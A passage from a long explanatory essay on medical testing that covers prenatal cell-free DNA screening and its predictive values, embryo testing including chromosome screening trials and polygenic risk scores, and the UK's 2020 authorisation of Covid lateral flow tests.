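- 50 fetuses have the deletion, and the test flags 45 of them.
- 999,950 do not have it, and the test wrongly flags about 1,000.

Only 45 of about 1,045 positive results are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 4%. If all 1,045 women then have an invasive test, one or two will miscarry because of it. A negative result changes little, since it lowers the risk from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 200,000.

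The test is reasonably good, since a positive result multiplies the odds of the deletion by 900. But the deletion is so rare that this only raises the odds from 1:19,999 to about 1:22. If the condition affected 1 in 400 pregnancies, about 69% of positive results would be correct. At 1 in 20,000, half of them would be correct only if the test wrongly flagged about one healthy fetus in 22,000.

In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients and doctors about this problem in *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results*. Citing published studies, it put the positive predictive value at about 90% for Down's syndrome and 2 to 30% for microdeletions, depending on the condition. DiGeorge syndrome, the most common microdeletion syndrome, was at the top of that range. Some laboratories advertised their tests as "reliable" and "highly accurate". The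 agency knew of women who had ended pregnancies based on a screening result alone, and of other cases in which a diagnostic test had shown that a flagged fetus was healthy.

The FDA had not reviewed any of these tests. They were laboratory-developed tests, which are designed and run by the same laboratory, and for decades the agency had chosen not to enforce most of its rules on them. It adopted a rule in 2024 to end that exemption, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025. Professional bodies have had more influence on which tests doctors order. At the time of the warning, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised against screening for missing or extra chromosomes beyond the original three trisomies. By the end of the year it recommended offering everyone screening for missing or extra sex chromosomes and, less firmly, for the DiGeorge deletion.

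Two recent studies measured how often the added findings are correct. *Clinical Utility of Opportunistic Genome-Wide cfDNA Prenatal Screening in Intermediate-Risk Pregnancies* reports on 9,059 expanded tests at two Spanish public hospitals. *The evolution of cell-free fetal DNA testing* covers 6,220 women in China.

| Finding | Correct positives, Spain | Correct positives, China |
|---|---|---|
| Trisomy 21 | – | 87% (26 of 30) |
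| Sex chromosomes | 58% | 31% (8 of 26) |
| Rare trisomies, in the fetus | 5.5% | 13% (2 of 15) |
| Deletions and duplications | 12.8% (deletions alone: 31%) | 44% (15 of 34) |

The gaps between the two columns are partly due to chance, because the numbers are small. The results for deletions look better than the 4% in the example because genome-wide tests mostly look for larger changes, which are easier to detect, and count many different ones together. Trisomy 21 results also depend on which women are tested. *A case of Ewing's sarcoma identified via noninvasive prenatal testing* (Miyagami, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 96% of positive results were correct in Japan's national trial, which was mainly for women aged 35 or over.

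In the Chinese study, among women who had a confirmatory test, testing for the three original trisomies produced 34 correct positives and 8 false alarms. All the findings added by the expansion together produced 25 correct positives and 50 false alarms. Whether the extra findings justify the extra false alarms depends on how much the 25 families gained from knowing, which the study did not measure. The Spanish researchers considered several of their confirmed findings clinically important and said conventional screening would have missed them. But Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical experience of genome-wide non-invasive prenatal testing*, acknowledge that genome-wide testing is already widely used while the clinical data remain insufficient.

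### Reading every gene

The next step is to read individual genes. In August 2026 the American company BillionToOne promoted its single-gene test as a first screen for recessive conditions, which a child develops after inheriting a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. The title of the announcement, *Largest Prospective Study in General-Risk Pregnancies Strengthens Evidence* (2026), shows that the company intends to sell the test for ordinary pregnancies.

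In June 2026, researchers at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts presented a much broader test, which reads nearly 23,000 of the fetus's genes from the mother's blood. According to Europa Press' *Amniocentesis* (2026), they tried it in 565 pregnancies, at 17 weeks on average, and compared the results with sequencing after an invasive test. The method found 97.2% of the variants responsible for clinically important conditions. It also worked at ten weeks, and when as little as 3% of the DNA came from the placenta. The researchers eventually want to make it available in all pregnancies.

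The 97.2% is a sensitivity, which, as the arithmetic above shows, is a poor guide to whether a positive result in an ordinary pregnancy is correct. The women in the study had also had invasive tests, so their fetuses were probably more likely than average to have a genetic disorder. The method could be an improvement for a woman who would otherwise have amniocentesis because a scan looked abnormal, but offering it to every pregnant woman would raise the same problem of uncertain penetrance as sequencing newborns.

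### Cancers in the mother

NIPT has also revealed cancer in pregnant women, which it was not designed to find. Lo describes an early case in which two prenatal tests suggested an extra chromosome 13 and a missing chromosome 18. Amniocentesis showed that the fetus had normal chromosomes, but the mother had a cancer that had already spread. Tumour cells often gain and lose many pieces of chromosome, and Lenaerts, Theunis and colleagues (2023) report in *Non-invasive prenatal testing* that several such changes in one sample are particularly suggestive of cancer.

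Laboratories did not at first know what to do with these results. Scientific American's *A Prenatal Test of the Fetus Turns Up Cancers in Pregnant Mothers* reports that laboratories officially labelled the results "nonreportable", while doctors and counsellors told stories of laboratory staff quietly phoning to suggest that a patient get checked. In 2016 Illumina, which had seen such results in its own prenatal tests, set up GRAIL, the maker of Galleri.

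In 2019 Diana Bianchi, who directed the US institute for child health, began a study called IDENTIFY. According to The ASCO Post's *Detection of Occult Maternal Cancer Through Prenatal Cell-Free DNA Sequencing*, it offered a full cancer check to women who felt well but had received an unusual or unreadable prenatal blood test result from one of 12 commercial laboratories. Of the 107 women in the published results, 52 had cancer, most often lymphoma. ASCP's *Prenatal cfDNA-Sequencing, Cancer-Screening Protocol May Help Detect Cancer* (2024) reports that most were treated and are in remission, while seven with advanced cancers died.

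That is a strong reason to follow up such a result, but it is not evidence for using NIPT to look for cancer in pregnant women generally. Almost half of the women in IDENTIFY had cancer because the study admitted only those with very unusual results, and a normal result does not rule cancer out, since some tumours shed too little DNA to detect. *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, likewise treats such unusual results as incidental findings. Inside Precision Medicine reports that whole-body MRI was the best way of finding the tumours, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 88.5%. That specificity means about six false alarms among the 55 women without cancer.

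Doctors still have no agreed international policy on telling women when a prenatal test suggests they have cancer, according to *Incidental Detection of Diffuse Large B-cell Lymphoma by Non-invasive Prenatal Testing*, a Belgian case report. Withholding such a result seems hard to defend after the IDENTIFY study, but doctors should tell women before the test that it may reveal something about their own health.

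### Choice or prevention

Most screening programmes aim to reduce illness or death. Prenatal screening for Down's syndrome cannot do that, because there is no established prenatal treatment, and a woman who learns of the condition can only prepare for the birth or end the pregnancy. Preventing Down's syndrome therefore means preventing the birth of people who have it. Some early supporters had this aim. *Autonomy and prevention* (Dondorp, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) quotes two epidemiologists, Zena Stein and Mervyn Susser, who hoped that testing all pregnant women could bring "almost total prevention".

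Critics objected that such an aim would pressure women to end affected pregnancies and suggest to people with the condition that society would rather they had not been born. A broad consensus therefore formed, at least in Western countries, that screening should aim to let women make their own reproductive choices. Dondorp and his co-authors accept that screening will still reduce the number of affected births, and with it the cost of care, so a sceptic may conclude that the stated aim makes little difference.

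The aim of a screening programme affects how staff behave and how the programme judges its success. A midwife can recommend an HIV test because treatment protects the baby, but with screening for Down's syndrome she should help the woman decide without steering her. A programme that aims at prevention does better when more women take the test and more affected pregnancies end, while one that aims at choice succeeds equally well when a woman understands the offer and declines it.

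New uses of NIPT mix the two aims. The proportion of placental DNA, which many laboratories already measure as a quality check, is lower on average in pregnancies that later develop complications such as high blood pressure or premature birth. If further research shows that doctors can act on this, they could also use the same blood sample for ordinary prevention. But a woman who wanted only that information might then feel obliged to accept screening for Down's syndrome too. A participant in a Dutch study also worried that people would forget what NIPT was really about. Dondorp and colleagues want programmes to offer the two kinds of screening separately wherever possible, even if the laboratory runs them together.

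Sometimes this is impossible. When NIPT detects a rare trisomy, the fetus has it in only about 5% of cases. In the others, the abnormality is confined to the placenta, and the pregnancy has a higher risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure), low birth weight and early delivery. The same result may therefore lead to a decision about ending the pregnancy or to closer monitoring, and the woman needs an invasive test to find out whether the fetus is affected. If closer monitoring helps, the 5.5% in the Spanish study understates the value of these results.

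For such cases, the researchers reject making either prevention or choice the only aim. Aiming only at prevention could take away women's freedom to decide about untreatable findings, while aiming only at choice would require doctors to stay neutral even when a safe treatment could greatly help a child the mother has already decided to have. They propose that counselling about whether to take the test, and about ending a pregnancy, should stay as neutral as possible, but that doctors may recommend treatment in a case like that one. This works well when there is no treatment or when a treatment is safe and effective. It gives less guidance when a treatment is risky or only partly effective, as with surgery on a fetus with spina bifida. The researchers leave the detailed rules to be developed from experience with ultrasound scans, which have always mixed the two aims.

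### Whether an easy test weakens consent

Amniocentesis can cause a miscarriage, which gives a woman an obvious reason to think before having it. Because NIPT needs only a blood sample, Kater‐Kuipers, de Beaufort and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking counselling in prenatal screening*, worry that women may accept it as one more routine blood test and then face decisions about invasive testing and abortion that they had never considered. Ethicists call this routinisation. Giving women more technical information may not help, since a long list of rare conditions can overwhelm them. The researchers suggest that counsellors ask whether and why a woman would want to know about a genetic disorder before they explain the test and invite a decision. If the result is abnormal, a further conversation would help her decide what to do.

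The Dutch evidence on consent is fairly reassuring. Horn describes a survey of 751 pregnant women, most of whom had made an informed choice in line with their values and felt no social pressure. In interviews, 29 other women did not regard taking the test as part of being a good mother. However, Dutch women see a certified counsellor, who must first ask whether they want to hear about screening, and at the time they paid €175 for the test. These arrangements make it clear that the test is optional. The findings show that careful counselling can protect consent, but they do not show what happens where a clinic adds NIPT to a standard set of blood tests.

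The interviews also raise a concern about wider testing. The women felt no duty to take the test, largely because it looked for conditions that nobody could treat or prevent, other than by ending the pregnancy. The interviewers concluded that pressure to take NIPT might grow if it began to cover treatable conditions.

### Limiting the test to serious conditions

One proposed limit is to test only for serious conditions. In 2017 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, recommended that NIPT should not be used to look for less significant conditions, such as triple X syndrome, in which a girl has an extra X chromosome, or a syndrome that causes cleft lip and palate. Supporters hope this limit would discourage selection for trivial reasons and reduce the harm to disabled people.

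Taylor-Sands, Johnston and Mills (2024) argue against such a threshold in *Should the scope of NIPT be limited by a 'threshold of seriousness'?* First, they say the line is arbitrary. In a survey they cite, 1,264 genetics professionals gave examples of lethal, serious and not serious conditions, and 46% of the 267 conditions that some called serious also appeared on the "not serious" list. People with conditions that doctors classify as serious often report good health and a good quality of life. Second, they argue that an official list stigmatises, because including a condition suggests that it is bad enough to avoid. Down Syndrome Australia has reported that people draw this conclusion from the existence of screening. Finally, they argue that a limit imposed by the state or doctors restricts women's autonomy. They would rather improve counselling and let each woman decide what to test for.

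The survey shows that the boundary is vague, but some cases still fall clearly on either side. A public programme also has to choose which conditions to pay for, so it will have a list whatever principle it uses. The objection about stigma applies to any such list, including the original three trisomies. The alternative also has a practical weakness, which the three researchers acknowledge. In their own survey of Australian professionals, only just over half thought counselling before NIPT prepared women moderately well for possible results, and a fifth thought it inadequate. A longer menu would need better counselling than women now get.

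Taylor-Sands and colleagues allow for limits based on how well the test performs, and these may be a better place to start. A programme could add a condition only if a reasonable share of positive results for it are correct. This would exclude many rare deletions without an official judgement about whose life is seriously impaired, but it would not settle whether to include a mild condition that the test detects accurately.

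### Traits that are not diseases

Bowman-Smart, Gyngell and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invasive prenatal testing for ‘non-medical’ traits*, point out that NIPT already covers some things that are hardly medical. Many providers report the sex of the fetus, and 31% of women in an Australian survey gave learning the sex as one reason for taking the test. Providers also report triple X syndrome, which lowers IQ by about 20 points on average but usually doesn't cause intellectual disability. A Danish study found that 87% of those who have the syndrome are never diagnosed. In one Chinese study, 27% of women whose fetus had it ended the pregnancy.

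The researchers argue that if parents may act on triple X because it tends to lower cognitive ability, it is inconsistent to forbid a test for other genetic causes of the same effect. They add that the line between medical and non-medical is unclear. Exposure to lead before birth lowers a child's IQ by only about four points, yet governments treat it as a public health problem. Other supporters appeal to parents' reproductive freedom, or argue that parents have good reason to choose the child likely to have the best life.

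Opponents reply that such tests predict poorly. Scores that combine many genetic variants are less accurate for people without European ancestry, and a variant that lowers one risk may also affect a trait the parents value. If a laboratory reported every slightly raised risk, it would report some for almost every fetus. Women might then seek invasive tests to check them, which would defeat the purpose of a non-invasive test. There are also concerns that wealthier parents would gain an advantage and that children would grow up under expectations based on their results.

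The argument from consistency is sound, but a programme would be just as consistent if it stopped reporting triple X, and the English and Dutch programmes do not report sex chromosomes. Weak predictions also matter more during pregnancy than in choosing between embryos, because acting on the result means ending a pregnancy that the parents probably wanted. But poor accuracy may not keep such tests off the market. Bowman-Smart and colleagues expect that companies could sell them anyway if enough parents ask, and some firms already offer similar scores for embryos.

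## Embryo testing: from severe inherited disease to risk scores

The firms that sell trait scores for embryos use preimplantation genetic testing, which doctors developed for a small number of families with severe inherited disease. A laboratory tests embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a doctor transfers only suitable ones to the womb, so parents can avoid passing on a disease without having to consider ending a pregnancy. Doctors have since used the test for diseases of middle age and for genetic variants that raise the risk of disease without making it certain, as well as to help a sick sibling and to meet parents' preferences. They have also used it to try to make IVF more successful, the only one of these newer uses that researchers have compared with no testing in large randomised trials.

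### The first families

The woman takes hormones so that several eggs mature at once, and the laboratory fertilises them. *Embryonic Genetics*, a 2008 law article by Daar, describes the original method, in which an embryologist removed a single cell from a three-day-old embryo of about eight cells. Most laboratories now wait until the fifth or sixth day and take several cells from the outer layer, which will form the placenta.

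The first pregnancies after embryo testing came in 1990, according to *Evaluating standards for ‘serious’ disease for preimplantation genetic testing*, in families with diseases linked to the X chromosome. A woman who carries such a disease passes it on to half of her sons on average, while her daughters are usually healthy. The laboratory determined each embryo's sex, and doctors transferred only the females. This excluded healthy male embryos too, until laboratories could test for the mutations themselves.

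### New uses and the reasons for them

Huntington's disease destroys nerve cells, usually from middle age, and nearly everyone with the full mutation eventually develops it. Doctors justified testing embryos for it because the disease is severe and almost certain, even though the child would first have decades of good health. *ESHRE Task Force on Ethics and Law 22* (De Wert, Dondorp and colleagues, 2014), a statement for Europe's main fertility society, discusses a milder form of the mutation, which carries a risk of symptoms of at most 60% by age 65 and 70% by 75. The task force also accepts testing for this form, because some parents would find the risk intolerable and because the child might later face the same dilemma about having children.

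The next step was to test embryos for genes that make a disease more likely but not certain. Women with harmful BRCA variants have a lifetime risk of up to 80% for breast cancer and 60% for ovarian cancer. A carrier can greatly reduce these risks by having her breasts and ovaries removed. De Wert and his co-authors think the burden of such prevention is a reason to reject an embryo with the variant, though critics could object that the disease is preventable. Daar describes a Chicago man, Chad Kingsbury, who had lost his mother, grandfather and two uncles to an inherited colon cancer and used embryo testing to have a daughter without the mutation. In a survey she cites, 28% of American clinics had tested embryos for a disease that begins in adulthood. Parents who choose such a test have to guess how well doctors will be able to treat the disease decades later.

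Tissue matching meant that embryo testing could also benefit an existing sibling. Molly Nash, a five-year-old American, was close to death from Fanconi anaemia, in which the bone marrow fails, and doctors could not find a matching donor. Her parents used IVF and embryo testing to have a child who was free of the disease and a tissue match for Molly. Adam was born in August 2000, and doctors gave Molly blood from his umbilical cord. She regained much of her strength within months.

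An embryo of such parents has a three-in-four chance of not having the disease and a one-in-four chance of matching the sibling, so only about three in 16 meet both conditions. The parents therefore pass over healthy embryos that do not match. This seems acceptable when the donation is cord blood, because collecting it does not harm the new baby. It would be harder to defend if the family already expected to ask the child for bone marrow or an organ later.

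Sex selection was part of embryo testing from the start, but its purpose changed. A man with haemophilia, a bleeding disorder linked to the X chromosome, will have healthy sons, but all his daughters will be carriers, and each of their children will have a one-in-four chance of the disease. De Wert and colleagues would let him choose sons so that no daughter has to worry about passing on the disease, although none of his own children would be ill. The 2012 review *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues Impacted by Modern Assisted Reproductive Technologies* reports that parents were already choosing embryos by sex alone, and warns that this could skew the sex ratio in countries that favour one sex.

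In the American survey, 3% of clinics that tested embryos had helped parents select for a disability. The task force considers this unacceptable, even for deaf parents who want a deaf child, since it believes parents and doctors who can choose between embryos should prefer the one likely to have better health.

### Chromosome screening

Embryo testing is most commonly used to find embryos with a missing or extra chromosome, which has little to do with inherited disease. Most of these embryos fail to implant or end in miscarriage. Beebeejaun, Bakalova and colleagues (2025), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Versus Morphological Selection in Women Aged 35–42*, put the share of embryos with this problem at 30 to 50% when the woman is 35 and at 80% or more from the age of 42. Clinics began offering to screen out these embryos in the 1990s, expecting that more women would have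 a baby.

Screening does not necessarily raise a woman's chance of having a baby, because it cannot improve an embryo. If she has three embryos and only one could become a baby, doctors who transfer them one at a time will usually reach that one anyway. Screening may spare her a failed transfer or a miscarriage first. But if the test wrongly rejects the good embryo, or the biopsy damages it, she loses her only chance of a baby from those embryos.

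In 2007 a Dutch trial found that embryo screening reduced women's chances of having a baby through IVF by about a third. Researchers randomly assigned 408 women aged 35 to 41 to up to three cycles of IVF, with or without screening. At 12 weeks, 25% of the screened group had an ongoing pregnancy, compared with 37% of the unscreened group, and the live birth rate was lower by a similar proportion. Clinics had already been offering the test to women in this age group.

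Supporters of screening blamed the technique. The Dutch laboratories had removed a cell on the third day, when the embryo has few to spare, and the older tests covered only some of the chromosomes. Laboratories then switched to later biopsies and to sequencing, which covers all the chromosomes. The STAR trial of 2019 tested this newer version in 661 women aged 25 to 40 and found almost no difference overall. Among those aged 35 to 40, 51% of transfers in the screened group led to an ongoing pregnancy, compared with 37% in the other group, and supporters often cite this result. But that comparison leaves out women who had no embryo to transfer after screening. When the researchers counted every woman randomised in that age group, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

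Clinics were already screening embryos before the trial. According to MDedge's *2023 Update on fertility* (2023), 43.8% of American embryo transfers in 2019 included a screened embryo.

Three later trials followed women through up to three transfers, which is a fairer test because it takes into account the harm of discarding a good embryo. *Live Birth with or without Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2021) covered women with good prospects, whose average age was 29. *Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy versus no genetic testing* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covered couples in which the man had severe fertility problems. The third was the small London trial by Beebeejaun and colleagues.

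| Trial | Participants | Main outcome | Screened | Not screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch trial, 2007 | 408 women, 35–41 | Live birth | 24% | 35% |
| STAR, 2019 | 661 women, 25–40 | Ongoing pregnancy | 41.8% | 43.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, 2021 | 1,212 women, 20–37 | Live birth, up to three transfers | 77.2% | 81.8% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 450 couples | Live birth, up to three transfers | 60.4% | 60.9% |
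| Beebeejaun and colleagues, 2025 | 100 women, 35–42 | Live birth, up to three transfers | 72% | 52% |

In the two larger trials since 2021, screening reduced miscarriages, from 12.6% to 8.7% in the first and from 22.7% to 11.1% in the second. This is a real benefit to women who would otherwise miscarry, but clinics originally promised a different one.

Older women may be an exception, since more of their embryos are abnormal. The London study had only 50 women in each group, and its impressive-looking result was not statistically significant after adjustment for age and other differences. The researchers mainly wanted to learn whether a full trial was feasible. One obstacle was that some women preferred to pay for screening privately, so early adoption is again making evidence harder to collect.

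Official advice is also mixed. NICE's *Pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy as a fertility treatment add-on* (2026) sets out the ratings of Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). For most patients, the HFEA rates screening green for reducing miscarriage but red for increasing the chance of a baby, meaning that it may make treatment less effective or less safe. For older women, both ratings are grey because there is too little evidence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded in *The use of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (2024) that nobody had demonstrated the test's value for routine use.

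The finding on miscarriage has encouraged another extension, to couples who conceive easily but keep losing pregnancies. They would have to start IVF just to get the screening. *PGT-A versus expectant management for fertile patients with recurrent pregnancy loss* (August 2026) found that 52.1% of patients who chose screening conceived a baby they carried to birth within a year, against 81.7% of similar patients who kept trying to conceive naturally. After five years the two groups had done about equally well. The patients chose their own treatment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Two other studies, neither of them randomised, looked at couples already in fertility treatment. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Improves Cumulative Live Birth Rate* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports more births with screening after repeated losses, while *Cumulative live birth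 following preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy versus conventional IVF/ICSI* found practically the same rate with and without it.

### The front door and the back door

Many European countries restrict testing embryos for inherited disease in two ways, which *Refining the ethics of preimplantation genetic diagnosis* (2019) calls the front-door and back-door rules. The front-door rule limits testing to couples at high risk of having a child with a serious condition. The back-door rule bars doctors from transferring any embryo with the condition they tested for.

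The front-door rule makes sense because a couple should have a serious reason for accepting the burdens of embryo testing. IVF is expensive and hard on the woman, the laboratory discards embryos, and the biopsy might carry undiscovered risks. De Wert and colleagues point out that the balance changes if the couple is having IVF anyway. An infertile couple has already accepted most of the burdens, so a less serious reason may justify adding a test. For example, some men are infertile because part of the Y chromosome is missing, and they would pass the problem on to their sons. Few people would recommend IVF just to prevent that, but a couple who need IVF could reasonably ask for a female embryo.

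By the same logic, the task force sees much less reason to refuse to test for phenylketonuria if the laboratory is already examining a couple's embryos for a fatal disease. Doctors can treat phenylketonuria with a diet, so it would hardly justify IVF by itself.

Each condition added to embryo testing leaves fewer embryos suitable for transfer. If each parent carries a different dominant mutation, an embryo has a one-in-two chance of avoiding each mutation and a one-in-four chance of avoiding both. Van der Schoot, Dondorp and colleagues (2019), in *Preimplantation genetic testing for more than one genetic condition*, reviewed all 40 Dutch couples who had asked for testing for two conditions since 1995. Sixteen couples began treatment. Of their 187 embryos, 47 were free of both conditions, and five healthy children were born.

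One of those couples said before IVF that they wanted to avoid both a brain malformation and Peutz–Jeghers syndrome, which causes growths in the gut and raises the risk of cancer. Three rounds of IVF produced no embryo free of both, and each time the couple asked the doctors to transfer one with Peutz–Jeghers syndrome. The doctors agreed, but none of the transfers led to a pregnancy.

Some professionals find such requests capricious. Van der Schoot and her co-authors think the requests can be reasonable, because the couple may still avoid the disease they fear most and this may be their last chance to have a genetically related child. They would refuse the transfer if both conditions were clearly severe and allow it if the second was mild. In cases between these, they want the doctor and the couple to decide together. Britain already permits transfers of last-chance embryos, including some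 with BRCA1 variants, if a clinical ethics committee approves each case.

The researchers say the argument for a lower standard holds only while the extra test adds little burden. If the woman needs another round of hormones to find an embryo without the milder condition, she is having IVF for that condition, which must then be serious enough by itself to justify it. This limit is sensible, but a clinic has to explain it before treatment starts, because a couple who have just learned that all their embryos are affected may find it hard to accept.

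### Britain's list and America's clinics

British law allows embryos to be tested for an inherited condition only where there is a significant risk of serious disability or illness. The HFEA judges each condition separately, and once it has approved one, any clinic with the right licence may test for it. It has now approved well over a thousand conditions. Tissue matching needs separate approval for each family, and selecting an embryo's sex for social reasons is illegal.

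A national committee in the Netherlands works in a similar way. It supported testing for 134 of the 192 conditions it considered between 2009 and 2024, or 70%, according to *Navigating the use of preimplantation genetic testing* (Kramers, van der Schoot and colleagues, 2026).

The United States has no comparable body. No federal law specifies which conditions or traits a clinic may test embryos for, so the clinic and the parents decide. This spares families with very rare diseases the wait for a committee's decision, but it also lets clinics introduce new uses without outside approval.

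Condition-by-condition licensing also has gaps. The seriousness standard is vague, which causes the same trouble in prenatal testing, and it does little to establish whether a test improves outcomes. British clinics may sell chromosome screening despite its red rating because the law separately allows tests for abnormalities that could prevent a live birth. The regulator can warn patients that the screening may not help them, but a warning is weaker than refusing a licence.

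### Adding up many small risks

Most common diseases do not come from one mutation. A polygenic score adds up many genetic variants, often thousands, weighting each by its small statistical association with a disease. *PEStimate*, a 2026 paper on a risk calculator, lists heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer and schizophrenia among the conditions for which companies now score embryos. The American company Genomic Prediction began doing so in 2019. Treff, Eccles and colleagues, most of them employees of the company, argued in *Utility and First Clinical Application of Screening Embryos for Polygenic Disease Risk* (2019) that scores can identify risks as high as those from single mutations. Some people with extreme scores do face risks that high, but few embryos have such scores.

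*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* estimates the benefit with a standard model, in which susceptibility follows a bell curve and people above a threshold fall ill. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, which puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and the score explains 7% of the variation in susceptibility, about as much as schizophrenia scores explain in people of European ancestry.

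The variance in scores among embryos from the same couple is about half that in the whole population. One standard deviation in score among these embryos therefore corresponds to √(0.07 ÷ 2), or 0.19, standard deviations of susceptibility. The lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the couple's mean. Choosing that embryo lowers the expected susceptibility by 1.16 × 0.19, or 0.22, standard deviations and about halves the number of people above the threshold.

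| How the couple chooses | Child's risk | Couples per case prevented |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00% | – |
| Avoids only embryos in the top 2% of scores | 0.96% | about 2,600 |
| Takes the lower of two scores | 0.72% | about 360 |
| Takes the lowest of five scores | 0.51% | about 200 |

A company could truthfully advertise the last row as halving the risk, although the absolute reduction is half a percentage point. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes all five embryos could become babies. Many transfers fail, and an older patient may have only one or two embryos to choose from. Selecting against one disease may also slightly raise the risk of another.

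### Claims and replies

Nucleus Genomics, an American company that began selling embryo scores in 2025, says it can predict height, body mass index and intelligence as well as screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos.

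If that number is the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten embryos, choosing the top embryo instead of a random one would gain only half as much, about seven IQ points. Even that gain would require the score to explain nearly a fifth of the variation in IQ. Scores for intelligence also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect the home in which people grew up. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, describes the expected gains in height or intelligence as small and uncertain.

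In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. The company said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

Professional bodies object to the whole practice of choosing embryos by risk score. The European Society of Human Genetics called it unproven and unethical in 2021, and Porneso writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) that professional organisations now describe the companies' promises as premature and reckless, while scientists are divided. The main complaints are that the scores predict poorly, that couples have few embryos to choose from, and that nobody can check the predictions by experiment. Researchers could measure within about a year or two whether chromosome screening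 led to more births, but a child whose parents chose an embryo by its score in 2019 is still at primary school and will not reach the usual age for heart disease for several decades.

Supporters have tried to get around this delay by studying adults. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* examined, in effect, how often the sibling with the lower risk score had stayed free of disease in 11,883 pairs of adult siblings. It found a measurable reduction in risk. This is fair evidence that scores can distinguish between siblings, which some critics had doubted. But the siblings grew up under different conditions and with different medicine than children born now will, and the study cannot establish that choosing an embryo this way does the child more good than harm overall.

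Supporters also argue that doctors have to choose an embryo somehow. Doctors already rank embryos by their appearance under the microscope, so a weak prediction about health may be better than none. According to *Mapping ethical, legal, and social implications (ELSI) of preimplantation genetic testing (PGT)*, some supporters go further and cite the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who argued in 2001 that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life.

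The argument from ranking, like the case for loosening the front-door rule, is reasonable for couples who are already having IVF, have several good embryos and have a family history of schizophrenia. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score for that disease may help a little and probably does little harm, provided that nobody discards the others because of their scores. The argument does not support advertising the scores to people who can conceive without help. They would have to go through hormone injections and an operation to collect eggs, and pay a large bill, to lower a 1% risk by half a percentage point.

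## Covid rapid tests: from finding cases to clearing people for activities

Britain kept using the same Covid rapid tests for the same virus but changed what it decided from the results, whereas embryo testing spread to new conditions and new groups of parents. In December 2020 the British regulator allowed the government to use a rapid test sold by the American company Innova to find infected people who had no symptoms. It did not allow "test to enable", in which a negative result lets people do something they would otherwise have to avoid. Within two weeks the government was telling schools that pupils who had been close to a case could stay in class if they tested negative every day. Six months later the regulator itself authorised single tests before an activity, and its expert advisers objected.

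### The authorisation of December 2020

The Innova kit is a lateral flow test. The user swabs the nose and throat, stirs the swab in liquid and puts a few drops on a strip. Antibodies on the strip capture a protein from the virus and form a coloured line if enough of it is present. The result takes up to half an hour and needs no laboratory. PCR, the standard laboratory test, copies the virus's genetic material many times, so it can detect much smaller amounts.

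In September 2020 the BMJ received leaked UK government plans for mass testing, known as Operation Moonshot. The government hoped that six million tests a day, at a cost of over £100 billion, would avoid a second lockdown before a vaccine arrived. Deeks (2025), in *Witness Statement of Jon Deeks*, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the plans assumed rapid tests would have a sensitivity of 80 to 100%. Deeks, a biostatistician at the University of Birmingham, led Cochrane's reviews of Covid tests and later joined the regulator's advisory group. His account is well informed but not neutral, because he was also one of the Innova test's most prominent critics.

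Innova's kit already had a European CE mark for use by professionals, but the government wanted people to test themselves at home, which the mark did not cover. The Department of Health and Social Care therefore became the legal manufacturer of a repackaged version and asked the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for an exceptional authorisation. NHS Test and Trace (2024) describes this as the correct process for a product that no British approved body has yet assessed.

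MHRA's *Authorisation of Special Use of DHSC COVID-19 Self-Test Kit* (22 December 2020) permitted testing large parts of the population to detect infection in people without symptoms. The agency would not support "test to enable", the use of negative results to clear people for activities, until it had evidence for it. As a condition of the authorisation, the instructions had to explain that a negative result did not exclude infection and that users should keep following the rules on social distancing. The Department of Health and Social Care also had to change an instructional video because the agency considered its mention of "relief from having a negative result" misleading. The authorisation would last six months at most, and the department had three weeks to submit plans for studying how well the test performed in use.

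### Acting on a positive and acting on a negative

The MHRA had allowed people to act on a positive result (rule-in use) but not on a negative one (rule-out use). The difference matters because of what people would have done without the test.

Suppose ten people are infected without knowing it, and a test detects six of them. If the test is used to find cases among people who would otherwise go about their lives as usual (rule-in use), six go home and four carry on as before. If it is used to clear people who would otherwise stay at home because they had been near a case (rule-out use), six stay at home and four go out. The test is equally accurate both times, but the first use reduces the spread of infection and the second may increase it.

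Mahase (2020), in *Covid-19*, a BMJ news report, quotes the best-known defence of the Innova test, from John Bell, a professor of medicine at Oxford: "Every successful positive you get with these tests is a win". This is a good argument for using the test to find cases, since even a test that misses half of all infections detects some that would otherwise go undetected. It does not support using the test to clear people for activities, because the infected people it misses would be cleared too.

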